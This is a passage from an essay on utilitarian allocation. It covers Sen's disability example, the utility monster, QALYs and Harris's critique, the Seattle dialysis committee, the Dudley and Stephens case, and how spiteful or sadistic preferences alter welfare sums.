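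His example is persuasive partly because few goods are of any use in a minute. A treatment that extended the minute to an hour might have enormous marginal utility, and a utilitarian would then want to pay for it. Ann's case differs because Sen stipulates that extra income does help her.

Mirrlees could still say that a prudent person with an even chance of being Ann or Ben would choose 2 units for Ann and 8 for Ben. That is correct if the person maximises expected welfare. It is Harsanyi's equal-chance argument applied to a society of two. But someone planning for their own possible futures accepts less in one future in exchange for more in another. If Ann has been disabled from birth, she never had a chance of enjoying Ben's 8 units. The reply works only for people who already think that a choice made with an equal chance of being either person can justify Ann's loss to her.

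Mirrlees is much less confident about most real disabilities. He finds it hard to imagine being a person whose situation is very different from his own, and knows of no good test of whether he has succeeded. He says it would not be unreasonable to refuse to judge, but that someone who refuses should not mind what is done about the disabled person. He thinks a position of complete ignorance is untenable, because nobody would be indifferent to a proposal to give half the national product to the blind and nothing to the deaf. He recommends assigning probabilities to the experiences the person might be having and using the expected welfare.

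Suppose we think Ann is as likely to get one and a half times as much welfare as Ben from any income as to get half as much. On average she gets the same as he does, so giving them 5 units each produces the highest expected total. A utilitarian who is unsure how well Ann converts income into welfare therefore has no general reason to give her less, unless there is evidence that she tends to get less welfare than Ben from the same income.

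Mirrlees also argues that ranking outcomes by the worst-off person's welfare requires information that is harder to get than the information needed to rank them by total welfare. People's choices can show how much they think money would help them if they had no arms, which is all that the sum requires. Their choices do not show how much worse off they would be without arms, unless they can affect the probability of losing them. Ranking by the worst-off person requires knowing who is worse off, as does the Weak Equity Axiom, so both face this difficulty. But people do affect their chances of disability when they decide whether to take a dangerous job or wear a seat belt.

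### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case of the same mechanism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His "utility monster" gains far more welfare from any sacrifice people make for it than they lose. Maximising total welfare then seems to require sacrificing everybody to the monster. Ben is a mild utility monster because he gets twice as much welfare as Ann from the same income.

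One reply is that even a monster would get less and less from additional resources. The table shows how much this helps, assuming a million ordinary people and one monster. The left-hand column gives the monster's gain from an extra unit of resources as a multiple of an ordinary person's gain at the same income.

| Monster's marginal utility as a multiple of other people's | Its share of all income, square-root welfare | Its share of all income, logarithmic welfare |
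|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 50% |

Diminishing returns protect ordinary people well against a monster with a hundred times their capacity for welfare, and if welfare is logarithmic in income, even one with ten thousand times their capacity is little threat. But Nozick can stipulate a monster without diminishing returns. Suppose it gets 1 unit of welfare from every unit of income, however much it already has, while everyone else gets welfare √*x* from income *x*. If there is enough income, total welfare is highest when each ordinary person has a quarter of a unit and the monster has the rest, so if the economy then doubles, the monster gets all the growth.

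The British philosopher Derek Parfit replied that we cannot imagine such a creature. It would need to be millions of times better off than a very fortunate human, and he thought our reactions to something so far outside our experience may be worthless. This objection is reasonable for the lower rows of the table, but the creature may not remain unimaginable. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2021 that digital minds could one day get far more happiness than humans from the same resources, for instance by running much faster. Parfit's reply also does not apply to Sen's example, which only requires us to imagine one person getting twice as much welfare from an income as another.

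A utilitarian can also accept the conclusion. If the monster exists, keeping resources from it means giving up a vast amount of happiness for a much smaller amount, and the monster's happiness matters to it as much as ours does to us. This reply is consistent, and it is the only one of the three that defends the sum. But it also commits the utilitarian to leaving Ann with 2 units, which many people will find harder to accept than sacrifices to an imaginary creature.

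Someone might instead try to remove the monster by scoring everyone's welfare from 0 to 1, as Peitler and Schlag do. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, describes a common version that uses the same two reference situations for everybody. If having no income scores 0 and having all 10 units scores 1, Ann and Ben both have welfare √(*x*/10), so the sum is highest when each gets 5 units, and the monster would also be treated like anyone else.

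But this assumes away the difference Sen was asking about. It sets the units so that Ann's welfare equals Ben's at every income, whatever their lives are like. It also gives her half the income when she really gets only a hundredth as much welfare from it as he does, so it has the same defect as the Weak Equity Axiom.

Hammitt thinks there is no objective way to compare people's marginal utilities. He also thinks it is impractical to adjust public policy for differences in how well people convert resources into welfare, since nobody can identify utility monsters or rule them out. He would base the weights on characteristics that officials can observe, such as income and health. Ben could then no longer get a larger share by claiming to be a pleasure-wizard. Ann's position is less secure, because disability is often observable and officials may have beliefs about how it affects marginal utility.

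### Whether disability lowers marginal utility

Some utilitarians think those beliefs should usually favour disabled people. Stein (2002), in *Utilitarianism and the Disabled*, argues that utilitarianism divides resources between disabled and nondisabled people more convincingly than equal resources or equal welfare would. Equal resources would leave Ann with 5 units even when her wheelchair and carer use up 3 of them, whereas maximising total welfare would give her 6.5. Equal welfare would give her nearly everything even when she gains almost no welfare from it. Whether Stein's defence succeeds in practice depends on how often disability raises marginal utility rather than lowering it.

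*Disability and Marginal Utility of Income* (Tengstam, 2014) tested this with hypothetical choices. Participants imagined not knowing who they would be and chose between lotteries that determined both their income and whether they had been paralysed in both legs from birth. Most people's choices implied that extra income would be worth more to them if they were paralysed. In the working-paper version, the median ratio of its value with paralysis to its value without is between 1.16 and 1.92, depending on the estimate. If that ratio held at every income and welfare followed the square-root curve, the paralysed person would get between 5.7 and 7.9 units out of 10.

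Most of these participants were guessing at a life they had not led. However, participants with experience of mobility impairment tended to have higher ratios, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the whole result. Supporters of the Left, Social Democratic, Green and Liberal parties also had higher ratios, which suggests that views about fairness may have influenced some choices. Hammitt makes the more basic objection that choices between gambles need not measure amounts of welfare, as Sen did in response to Harsanyi's theorem.

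Surveys of life satisfaction do not rely on the lotteries. In *Income–Well‐Being Gradient in Sickness and Health*, Kanninen, Böckerman and Suoniemi (2026) compared the same Germans in healthy years and in years when they missed more than six weeks of work through sickness. At a given income, people were less satisfied in the sick years, but extra income was associated with a larger gain in satisfaction in those years. They attribute this to a fixed cost of sickness, which works like the 3 units that Ann has to spend on her disability. The sample included only people who worked more than 1,000 hours in the year, so it provides little evidence about those who cannot work at all.

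Other evidence points the opposite way. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of chronic diseases goes with a 10 to 25 per cent fall in the marginal utility of consumption. On the square-root curve, such a person would get between 3.6 and 4.5 units out of 10, which is a much milder version of Sen's case.

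These findings need not conflict, because illness and disability can have both effects. Hammitt notes that poor health limits what people can enjoy buying, while medical bills make money more urgent. Suppose Ann's disability uses up 3 units of income and halves the welfare she gets from the rest. If she and Ben both have slightly less than 4 units, an extra unit helps her more than him. If they both have more than 4, it helps him more. The split with the highest total welfare gives her 4.4 units, 3 of which cover her costs. If a health service had already paid those costs, a researcher would see only that Ann gets less from her spending, and would conclude that disability reduces marginal utility. So a utilitarian might have good reason to pay for Ann's wheelchair and to give her less spending money than Ben.

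### What disabled people report

The other half of Sen's premise, that disabled people are worse off at the same income, is also uncertain. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* describes the "disability paradox", the tendency of people with significant disabilities or chronic illnesses to report higher wellbeing than others would predict. If Ann is as well off as Ben at the same income, the Weak Equity Axiom does not apply to her.

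Some of the difference might come from how people use the scale, since a disabled person who rates their life 7 out of 10 may be comparing it with the lives of other disabled people. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites research suggesting that this cannot be the main explanation. Healthy people who imagine being disabled concentrate on what would change and underestimate how far they would adapt. This is a reason to distrust Mirrlees's method of asking what he would want in another person's condition, as he partly admits.

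The paradox is compatible with disability lowering welfare, because people can report higher wellbeing than outsiders expect but lower wellbeing than they did before becoming disabled. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults* cites evidence that disabled people's happiness and life satisfaction are significantly lower than other people's. According to *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, studies that follow people over time have found that becoming disabled can reduce wellbeing, in some cases for the long term. People who become disabled when young or old tend to report steeper declines than those who become disabled in mid-life.

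The same Australian study mentions Koch's suggestion that social support and financial resources could explain why many disabled people report a high quality of life. If so, it would be a mistake to infer from their satisfaction that they need less money, because the money may be what produces it. We can infer little about people's marginal utility from their level of welfare, whether it is high or low.

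A utilitarian dividing income can therefore ignore most of the argument about how happy disabled people are, and consider only how more income would change their welfare. A utilitarian deciding who survives must also consider how high each person's welfare would be, because the sum then includes all the welfare that person would have if they lived.

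## Choosing whom to save by usefulness or expected health

When only some people can survive, the utilitarian sum also includes each person's usefulness to society. Such usefulness helped decide who died in a famous English murder case.

### The cabin boy

In July 1884, the English seamen Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens and a man named Brooks, with their seventeen-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker, took to an open boat in a storm 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. They had two tins of turnips and no water. They caught a turtle, finished it on the twelfth day, and ate nothing for the next eight. Lord Coleridge's judgment in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* records that Dudley proposed drawing lots and Brooks refused. Dudley and Stephens then spoke of their families and suggested killing the boy. Dudley killed him the next day, when Parker was too weak to resist. The three men lived on his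 body until a passing ship rescued them four days later.

Michael Sandel sets out the strongest case for the defence in *Justice* (2009). The argument is that one death saved three lives, that Parker was ill and would soon have died anyway, and that he was an orphan with no dependants, whereas Dudley and Stephens had families.

The number of lives saved does not explain why Parker was the victim. The jury found that, if anybody had to die, killing him was no more necessary than killing one of the men. A utilitarian choosing between them has to compare the value of each person's survival. Suppose that, if somebody else died, each man would certainly live another 30 years, while Parker, who was younger but ill, would have an 80 per cent chance of living another 45. Parker's survival is then worth 36 expected years and a man's is worth 30, so the utilitarian would spare Parker. If a man's death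 would also deprive his wife and children of as much welfare as ten years of life, his survival is worth 40, and the utilitarian would kill Parker. Parker's lack of a family, which was already a misfortune for him, therefore counts in favour of killing him.

If Parker's chance of surviving were only 50 per cent, the sum would favour killing him even without counting the men's families, because saving him would add only 22.5 expected years of life. Dudley and Stephens could not have estimated such figures fairly. Coleridge asked, "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?", and objected that the person who profits from the killing would also judge whether it was necessary. The court convicted both men of murder and sentenced them to death, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

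A utilitarian can share Coleridge's worry about who does the measuring. Sandel's other objection is that it is wrong to use a defenceless person in this way even if the benefits are greater. That objection also applies to a surgeon who kills one patient to transplant the organs into five others, but it has less force against a hospital with one machine and two dying patients, because the hospital has to choose and does not use the patient it turns away.

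### The Seattle committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, invented a tube that let patients with permanent kidney failure use a dialysis machine repeatedly. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) describes the Seattle centre that opened two years later with three machines and room for about nine patients. The doctors did not want to choose the patients alone, so the local medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous members of the public to do it.

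Shana Alexander (1962) made the committee famous in an article for *Life* magazine. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The doctors told them there were no guidelines. The members considered drawing straws, then decided to weigh each candidate's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential.

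Some judgments about usefulness came before the committee compared any patients. The doctors advised it to refuse children, partly because the treatment might terrify them and stunt their growth, and partly because accepting a child could mean refusing a parent. The committee considered only residents of Washington State, on the grounds that their taxes had paid for the research.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places and five candidates: a housewife with two children, a chemist, an accountant, a small businessman with three children, and an aircraft worker with six. One member favoured the chemist and the accountant because they were the best educated and might do most for society. Another was impressed that the businessman was active in his church. The housewife would have had to move her family to Seattle, which her husband could not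 afford. The committee chose the businessman and the aircraft worker.

According to Sanford, the banker argued against the chemist and the accountant because they had provided for their families, so the families would not become a burden on society. The state official complained that this penalised people for being prudent. Alexander concluded that a candidate would do well to father many children and then throw away all his money. She asked whether the better candidate was the man who would contribute most if he lived or the one who would leave the greatest burden if he died.

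A utilitarian does not have to choose between these two tests, because the work a patient would do and the hardship his family would escape both count towards how much better off other people would be if he lived. A man's savings do make his death less harmful to his children. But the committee had difficulty estimating the size of these effects, since it had almost no information beyond a report from each candidate's own doctor.

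Critics thought the committee filled the gaps with prejudice. Sanford quotes David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, who wrote in 1967 that the committee measured worth by a "middle-class suburban value system" and that the Pacific Northwest was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". A later article in the Los Angeles Times, *Questions of Life and Death*, listed wives, people of colour, the unmarried and the eccentric among those who did badly. In the University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, the kidney specialist Christopher Blagg estimates that the committee saw 80 medically suitable candidates between 1962 and 1967 and refused 20. That is too few cases to show how much each trait counted, but the stated criteria and the recorded arguments are better evidence that respectability did count.

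Sanford reports that patients also had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years, and that one small town held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to raise the sum for its milkman. This requirement is closer to Posner's wealth maximisation than to utilitarianism, since a patient's life depended on what he or his neighbours could pay. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to patients with kidney failure, which made the committee unnecessary.

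### Rescher and the lottery

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended a more systematic version of the committee's method in 1969. Braio's *Understanding Triage* quotes his claim that society "invests" a scarce treatment in one person instead of another, and is entitled to consider the probable "return". Rescher proposed two medical criteria, the chance of success and life expectancy, and three social ones: the patient's role in a family, likely future contributions and past services.

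Rescher's later newspaper article, *Whose Life Should We Save When Technology Is Scarce?*, described a points system that weights medical and non-medical factors equally. Other things being equal, a mother of four comes before a middle-aged bachelor, and there is a case for choosing a surgeon over a skilled labourer because the surgeon will save other people. The patients with the most points then enter a lottery, which Rescher saw as an admission that the scoring is imperfect.

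Rescher's scheme is only partly utilitarian. It counts past services as a matter of justice, even when rewarding them brings no further benefit. It would give points to the retired nurse whose forty years of work did nothing to protect her under the removal condition. A strict utilitarian would give her points only to the extent that rewarding nurses encourages other people to become nurses.

Braio sets Rescher between two other philosophers. Marc Basson wanted a committee to judge social usefulness at every stage and to use chance only when candidates were roughly equal. He argued that even people who would do badly under this method benefit from living in a community whose survivors contribute more. That may be true of someone who never needs the treatment, but it is little comfort to a person who has never been able to work and whose kidneys fail at thirty.

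James Childress preferred a lottery, or treating patients in order of arrival. He doubted that anyone could predict contributions accurately or compare the value of a poet's with a dentist's. He also thought ranking patients by their usefulness treats them as means to other people's ends and destroys their trust in doctors. But he allowed exceptions for people the community could not do without, such as a scientist whose work is essential to national survival in wartime. So he accepted that usefulness can matter when the stakes are high enough, and he disagreed with Rescher partly about how high they must be.

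Medical ethics has moved towards Childress's view. In *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), the American Medical Association rejects social worth as a basis for allocation. It accepts how likely a patient is to benefit, how long the benefit would last and how much the patient's quality of life would change. Under these criteria, a patient can't be given lower priority for being less useful than another, but can be for standing to gain less health.

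### Measuring health in QALYs

In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) imagines a friendless 70-year-old widower and a 40-year-old mother of three, who has a husband and a career, competing for a single dialysis place. She would probably gain more years of life, and her survival would also matter more to other people. Someone could accept the first reason for choosing her and reject the second.

Expected health is usually measured in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. As Beckstead and Ord explain in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of 1, where zero is equivalent to death. Multiplying the number of years by this weight gives the QALYs, so ten years in full health and twenty years at a weight of 0.5 are both worth 10.

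Suppose Ann and Ben will both die without an operation, and only one of them can have it. Either would live another 20 years with the operation. Ben would be in full health, while Ann has a permanent disability with a weight of 0.7. The table also includes an invented figure for the benefit each would bring to other people, in the same units.

| | Years gained | Quality weight | QALYs gained | Benefit to others | Total |
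|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 0.7 | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Ben | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A hospital that maximises QALYs saves Ben, while one that also counts social usefulness saves Ann, who is more useful. Ben's advantage in the QALY calculation does not depend on his work or family, and would disappear if Ann could expect slightly more than 28.5 years. Anything that lowers Ann's quality of life reduces the value of saving her, unlike in Sen's case, where only the benefit of extra income mattered.

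Counting QALYs often favours disabled people when a treatment improves health without extending life. If a treatment raised Ann's quality-of-life weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for 20 years, she would gain 4 QALYs, while raising Ben's from 0.95 to 1 for the same period would gain him 1 QALY. Pomona College's course notes *QALYs and the original position* attribute this point to the philosopher Peter Singer and his colleagues, who concede that counting QALYs can disadvantage disabled people when the treatment is life-saving.

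QALYs matter most in setting budgets. Lockwood (1988), in *Quality of Life and Resource Allocation*, reports estimates by the British economist Alan Williams that hospital dialysis cost £14,000 per QALY, a heart transplant £5,000 and a hip replacement £750. The money that bought one QALY through dialysis could have bought almost nineteen through hip replacements. Lockwood points out that, on these figures, a health service might have to stop long-term dialysis until it had cleared its waiting list for hip replacements. He remarks that the health economists had "rediscovered utilitarianism", although a QALY need not measure happiness.

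The weights may also be wrong. They mostly come from members of the public, and *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* (2020) found that disabled people define quality of life very differently. Young wheelchair users mention achievement, independence and the ability to adapt, which the standard questionnaires do not explicitly measure. If Ann's true weight were 0.9, saving her would be worth 18 QALYs, and Ben would still come first, but by 2 QALYs instead of 6.

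*The QALY is ableist* (2021) points out that some health states have weights below zero because they count as "worse than dead", so extending the life of someone in such a state produces negative QALYs. At a weight of −0.1, saving a person for 20 years counts as a loss of 2 QALYs. A hospital that followed these figures would leave that person to die even if the treatment were free and the person wanted it. A utilitarian who measures welfare by satisfied preferences has a strong reason to reject such a weight, because it contradicts the person's own preference.

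### Harris's objection

The best-known critic of QALYs is the British philosopher John Harris. In *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), he accepts that a patient may sensibly prefer a short healthy life to a long and painful one, but denies that a hospital should therefore save someone else because that person would have the healthier life. He argues that the value of a life is overwhelmingly its value to the person living it, and that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to be saved.

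Harris imagines six patients who would each gain one year from treatment and a seventh, George, who would gain seven years at five times the cost. Treating George gains seven years for money that would gain only five if spent on the others. Harris objects that choosing George sacrifices six lives for one. By his own figures the number is five, because the money for George could treat only five of the others, but his objection is just as strong with that correction.

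His other complaint is that QALYs put disabled people in "double jeopardy". Suppose an accident leaves someone paraplegic, and a hospital then refuses to save her life because of her paraplegia. The utilitarian can answer that the hospital does not mean to add to her misfortune and would give the same low priority to anyone who would gain as little. That is true, but she still dies because of a disability she would have been willing to live with.

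In *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009), Richard Chappell objects that Harris's alternative to QALYs, which counts each life equally however long it will last, makes giving two 90-year-olds another month more important than giving a teenager many decades. Harris allows that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having, but he leaves that judgment to the patient, and most people would want the month. Chappell thinks equal concern for people requires asking how much each stands to lose.

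Singer, McKie and colleagues, in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995), defended QALYs by asking what a self-interested person would choose without knowing which patient they would be. Pomona College's notes give the arithmetic for one of their cases, and the same method applies to Ann and Ben. A rule that saves Ben gives the chooser an even chance of 20 QALYs, or 10 expected QALYs. A coin toss gives a one-in-four chance of surviving as Ann and a one-in-four chance of surviving as Ben, or 8.5 expected QALYs in total, so the rule is better for the chooser. This is Harsanyi's equal-chance argument, and it has the same weakness if Ann was born disabled.

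Harris replied that a lottery makes everyone eligible to survive, whereas QALYs exclude half the candidates from the start. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues, in *Another peep behind the veil*, answered that being certain of a 50 per cent chance is still only having a 50 per cent chance. This is right for someone who does not yet know which candidate they are. But once Ann knows which candidate she is, the lottery gives her a half chance of living and the QALY rule gives her none, and she is the person the hospital has to justify its decision to.

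Rawls's rule of making the worst position as good as possible does not settle which patient to save, because one dies either way. According to Pomona College's notes, the rule does support Harris on dialysis and hip replacements. Living with a bad hip is better than dying of kidney failure, so Rawls's choosers would fund dialysis first.

Beckstead and Ord make the most difficult argument for Harris to answer. Alice and Beth are both 20 and have caught a disease that will soon kill them, and the hospital can treat only one. Using the weight of 0.5 that researchers commonly give to blindness, the options are:

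| Option | Who lives | Outcome | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Alice | 45 years, blind | 22.5 |
| Y | Beth | 60 years, blind | 30 |
| Z | Beth | 35 years, full health | 35 |

Y seems better than X because Beth would gain 15 more years in Y than Alice would in X, with the same disability. Z is better than Y because Beth prefers it and nobody else is affected. But anyone who opposes favouring healthy patients will rank X above Z, since Alice would live ten years longer in X than Beth would in Z, and only Alice's blindness counts against her. These three judgments form a cycle, so we must either reject at least one of them or accept preferences that leave no best option.

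The same problem affects proposals to count all years of survival equally. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that raises the chance of survival by the same amount for two groups. It is worth 0.72 QALYs to patients without a prior disability and 0.36 to patients with one, but 0.90 to both groups if quality is ignored. Ignoring quality seems fair between the groups, but applied to Beth alone, it would recommend 60 years of blindness over the 35 healthy years she wants.

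Harris can avoid this conclusion by denying that Y is better than X and tossing a coin between Alice and Beth. Beckstead and Ord think this becomes absurd as the difference in benefit grows, and with a gap of fifty years most people would agree. Their argument shows that a hospital cannot ignore disability when it compares patients, respect each patient's own trade-offs and always prefer larger benefits to smaller ones all at once. It does not prove that 0.7 of a healthy year is a fair value for a year of Ann's life.

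### QALYs and disability law

American law has mostly been consistent with Harris's view. In the early 1990s, Oregon ranked medical treatments so that its public insurance scheme could cover more people by paying for fewer services. Its first list relied heavily on cost-effectiveness and ranked capping teeth above removing an inflamed appendix. In 1992 the federal government rejected a revised list under the Americans with Disabilities Act because the ranking drew on a survey in which residents rated life with various disabilities. Federal officials approved another version the following year.

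The dispute returned with Covid-19, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. An Alabama emergency plan had described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possibly poor candidates for a ventilator. Disability groups complained, and in April 2020 the state agreed with the federal health department to withdraw the provision. The department told hospitals not to rely on stereotypes or on judgments about a disabled person's quality of life or worth, but let them consider individual medical evidence about whether a patient would survive. A disability could therefore still affect a patient's priority if it made treatment less likely to work.

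Federal restrictions on QALYs go back to the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added a similar restriction to drug price negotiations, forbidding the government to use research in a way that treats extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as less valuable. A health department rule that took effect in July 2024 bars organisations with federal health funding from denying services based on any measure that gives less value to extending life because of disability. The rule does not forbid them to measure improvements in quality of life, where QALYs tend to favour disabled patients.

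England still uses the QALY, but since 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on new treatments, has multiplied the QALYs gained by people with the most severe conditions by up to 1.7. In December 2025 the British government announced that the institute's usual limit would rise from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. A higher limit makes more treatments available to everyone but does not change how a disabled person's years are valued relative to anyone else's.

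### Whose sacrifice people accept

Rescher's method depends on people judging usefulness fairly, and psychologists have found reasons to doubt that they can. In 2010 Mina Cikara and colleagues asked volunteers in a brain scanner how acceptable it would be to kill one person to save five, varying the social groups of the one and the five. The volunteers found it most acceptable to sacrifice people stereotyped as neither warm nor competent, such as the homeless, and least acceptable to sacrifice someone else to save them. Brain-scanning experiments like this use small samples, so the order of the groups is more informative than the exact size of the differences.

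The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, was much larger. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed, making about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers varied the characters at random to estimate how much each trait mattered. High rather than low social status, such as being an executive rather than a homeless person, raised the probability of being spared by roughly a third. Age and the number of lives had larger effects. The visitors chose to take part, and many were young, educated men, so the sample does not represent the world's population.

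The design also forced people to favour somebody. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose to treat the characters equally, and most did. The original result therefore shows whom people tend to favour when they have to choose, but it doesn't show that they want cars or hospitals to rank lives by status.

Neither experiment shows how much of the preference comes from judgments about usefulness. Some participants may have assumed that a homeless person had fewer years left to live or fewer dependants, and others may simply have liked executives more. Even if every participant chose to save the executive, that would not make the homeless person's death the better outcome. For a utilitarian, that depends on how much welfare each person's survival would bring, and stereotypes are poor evidence of this.

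A biased committee can still do better than a lottery, though. In the table, saving Ann is worth 22 and saving Ben 20, so a coin toss is worth 21 on average. A committee that identifies the right patient 60 per cent of the time averages 21.2. If prejudice against disabled people reduces its success rate to 40 per cent, it averages 20.8 and the coin is better. The committee's advantage at 60 per cent is only 0.2, which a slight loss of trust in doctors among the other patients would outweigh.

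## How preferences for another's suffering change the sum

Prejudice can lead a committee to misjudge how much welfare a patient's survival would bring, and it can also change that amount. If people enjoy seeing a despised patient turned away, a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare has to include their enjoyment in the total. The patient's own life is worth as much as it would be without the prejudice, but saving it raises total welfare by less.

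Rawls (1999) writes in *A Theory of Justice* that when utilitarians add up satisfactions, "we ask no questions about their source or quality". If people take pleasure in discriminating against one another, or in raising their own self-respect by restricting others' freedom, utilitarians must weigh this pleasure by its intensity, like any other. They may still refuse to satisfy it, but only because it tends to be socially destructive and other policies would produce more welfare. Rawls accepts that restricting some people's liberty rarely produces the highest total, but he objects that the decision to restrict it should not depend on how much others enjoy the restriction.

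### Sadism, envy, grudgingness and spite

A sadist wants somebody to suffer, but many people who look like sadists want something else. Someone who loves bullfights may admire the matador's courage and not care about the bull. If breeders produced a bull that fought just as fiercely but felt nothing, this spectator would enjoy the fight as much as before, while a sadist would be disappointed. Other people want suffering only for those they think deserve it, such as an unfaithful husband or a murderer, and would defend the wish by appealing to justice.

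Rawls defines envy as hostility towards other people's greater good, even when it takes nothing away from us. An envious person would give something up to deprive them of it. This definition excludes calling a friend's marriage enviable, which is usually a compliment, and working harder to match a rival's success, which harms nobody. Rawls also separates envy from resentment, which is a moral feeling. A tenant can envy his landlord simply for having more, but to resent the landlord's wealth he must be prepared to show that the landlord has wronged him or that the law is unjust.

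Grudgingness, the reverse of envy, is the wish of better-off people that those below them stay there. Rawls calls such people spiteful if they would deny others even benefits that they do not need and could not use themselves. A landowner is grudging if he opposes a village school because he dislikes the idea of educated labourers, and spiteful if he would rather burn his old books than let the labourers have them.

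Envy is aimed at people who have more, so it reduces how much their gains raise the total and gives a utilitarian another reason to tax them. Grudgingness and spite are aimed at people who have less, which makes helping them harder to justify. Rawls's example of people who enjoy seeing others with less liberty belongs in this second group. Sadism can be aimed at anyone, though weak people are usually easier to hurt.

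Rawls points out that envious, grudging and spiteful people are all willing to give up something themselves so that others have less. How much they would give up is a rough measure of their hostility. If someone would give up 1 unit of their own welfare to make another person lose 10, they must get at least a tenth of a unit of satisfaction from each unit the other person loses. We can call this satisfaction per unit lost *a*.

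### Suffering that nobody hears about

Whether hostile people must know about the suffering to gain from it depends on what welfare is, as in the case of Mr A and the book. Suppose several thousand people hate a prisoner in a distant jail. If welfare is pleasure, the governor could treat him well and publish false reports of his misery, and total welfare would be higher than if the reports were true.

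If welfare is satisfied preference, these people benefit from his actual suffering but not from false reports of it. A preference utilitarian would have to count every one of them, even if they lived on different continents, knew nothing of one another and died without any news of him. Harsanyi's requirement that preferences be informed, careful and calm does not exclude them, because some sadists are well informed and calm.

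Refusing to count any preference about matters beyond a person's own experience causes problems when those preferences are kind. Suppose Bob cares more about Sally's pleasure than his own, and a benefactor can give either 5 units of pleasure to each of them or 9 to Sally and none to Bob. Maximising pleasure means giving them 5 each. But if both want Sally to have the 9, and would still want it after careful thought, the benefactor would be overruling them both for their own good. Similarly, suppose a woman would turn down a luxury cruise for a slightly better chance that people born after her death will live well. Booking her the cruise anyway because she would enjoy it does not obviously help her.

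Utilitarians therefore face a dilemma. If they count only some of what people want, they sometimes impose on people a view of what is good for them, but if they count everything, they have to include the wish that a prisoner suffer unseen. The dilemma is hardest for those who think no objective facts determine what is good for a person, since they cannot reply that the benefactor knows better than Bob and Sally.

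Most people would leave sadists' preferences out of the sum, but a preference utilitarian needs a reason to do so. If a million people want a desert they will never visit covered with statues, and one conservationist desperately wants the sand left alone, a preference utilitarian may side with the million. Every figure in the calculation could be the same if the million instead wanted the prisoner tortured and the prisoner desperately wanted to be left alone.

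### The 1,001st spectator

In *Justice*, Sandel gives the example of a crowd in a Roman arena cheering as a lion mauls a Christian. He asks whether a utilitarian could have any grounds for condemning the spectacle if enough Romans enjoyed it enough.

Suppose the victim loses *L* units of welfare and each of *n* spectators gains *a* for every unit the victim loses. The change in total welfare is:

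−*L* + *naL* = −(1 − *na*)*L*

The victim's welfare therefore has a weight of 1 − *na* in the sum. If *a* is 0.001 and the victim loses 100 units, each spectator gains 0.1. A thousand spectators together gain 100 units, which cancels the loss, and one more makes the total higher than if the victim had been left alone. A crowd of 50,000, roughly what the Colosseum held, would gain 5,000 units.

The spectators need not be especially cruel. With *a* at 0.001, a spectator would give up 1 unit of welfare only if the victim lost at least 1,000, and their friends might never notice the hostility. But 1,001 such spectators are enough to make the sum favour harming the victim, because sum-ranking counts every gain, however small.

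Smaller crowds can also harm the victim. With 400 such people, the victim's weight is 0.6, so a medicine worth 10 units to the victim adds only 6 to the total. A utilitarian would rather give it to a stranger who gains 7 and whom nobody dislikes. Affection raises the weight. If a child's two parents each lose half a unit of welfare for every unit the child loses, the child's weight starts at 2, and it takes 2,001 hostile people to make it negative. A person without a family, like Richard Parker in the lifeboat, lacks this protection.

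Sandel notes that a utilitarian might object to the arena games because they may coarsen people's habits and lead to violence in the streets, or because potential victims may live in fear of being next. In a city of a million people, an average loss of 0.01 units per person would total 10,000 units, twice what the crowd gains. But the argument from fear is weaker if the authorities take all their victims from one small group, because everyone else knows they are safe. Sandel also asks whether something important is missing if these are the only reasons to stop the games.

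Another reply is that the crowd could watch something else. If a chariot race would give each spectator 0.099 units, the mauling adds only 0.001 each, or 50 units in a crowd of 50,000. This is less than the 100 that the victim loses, so the race is better. The strength of this reply depends on what the crowd had come for. *The Lure of the Arena*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by the historian Garrett Fagan, reports that he attributes the games' appeal partly to the excitement of sport, the attraction of violence as entertainment and the satisfaction of prejudice. A race would provide the excitement, and stage fighting might provide some of the violence, but neither would satisfy a spectator who had come to see Christians die.

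### When everyone is hostile to everyone

The arena has one victim and a large crowd. Suppose instead that all *N* members of a society are equally hostile to one another. A person's direct welfare is what they get from their own life, and their overall welfare also includes their feelings about how others fare. Let *X* be the total of everyone's direct welfare.

If people are hostile to one another's direct welfare, each unit that one person gains costs each of the other *N* − 1 people *a* units. Total overall welfare is then:

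*X*(1 − *a*(*N* − 1))

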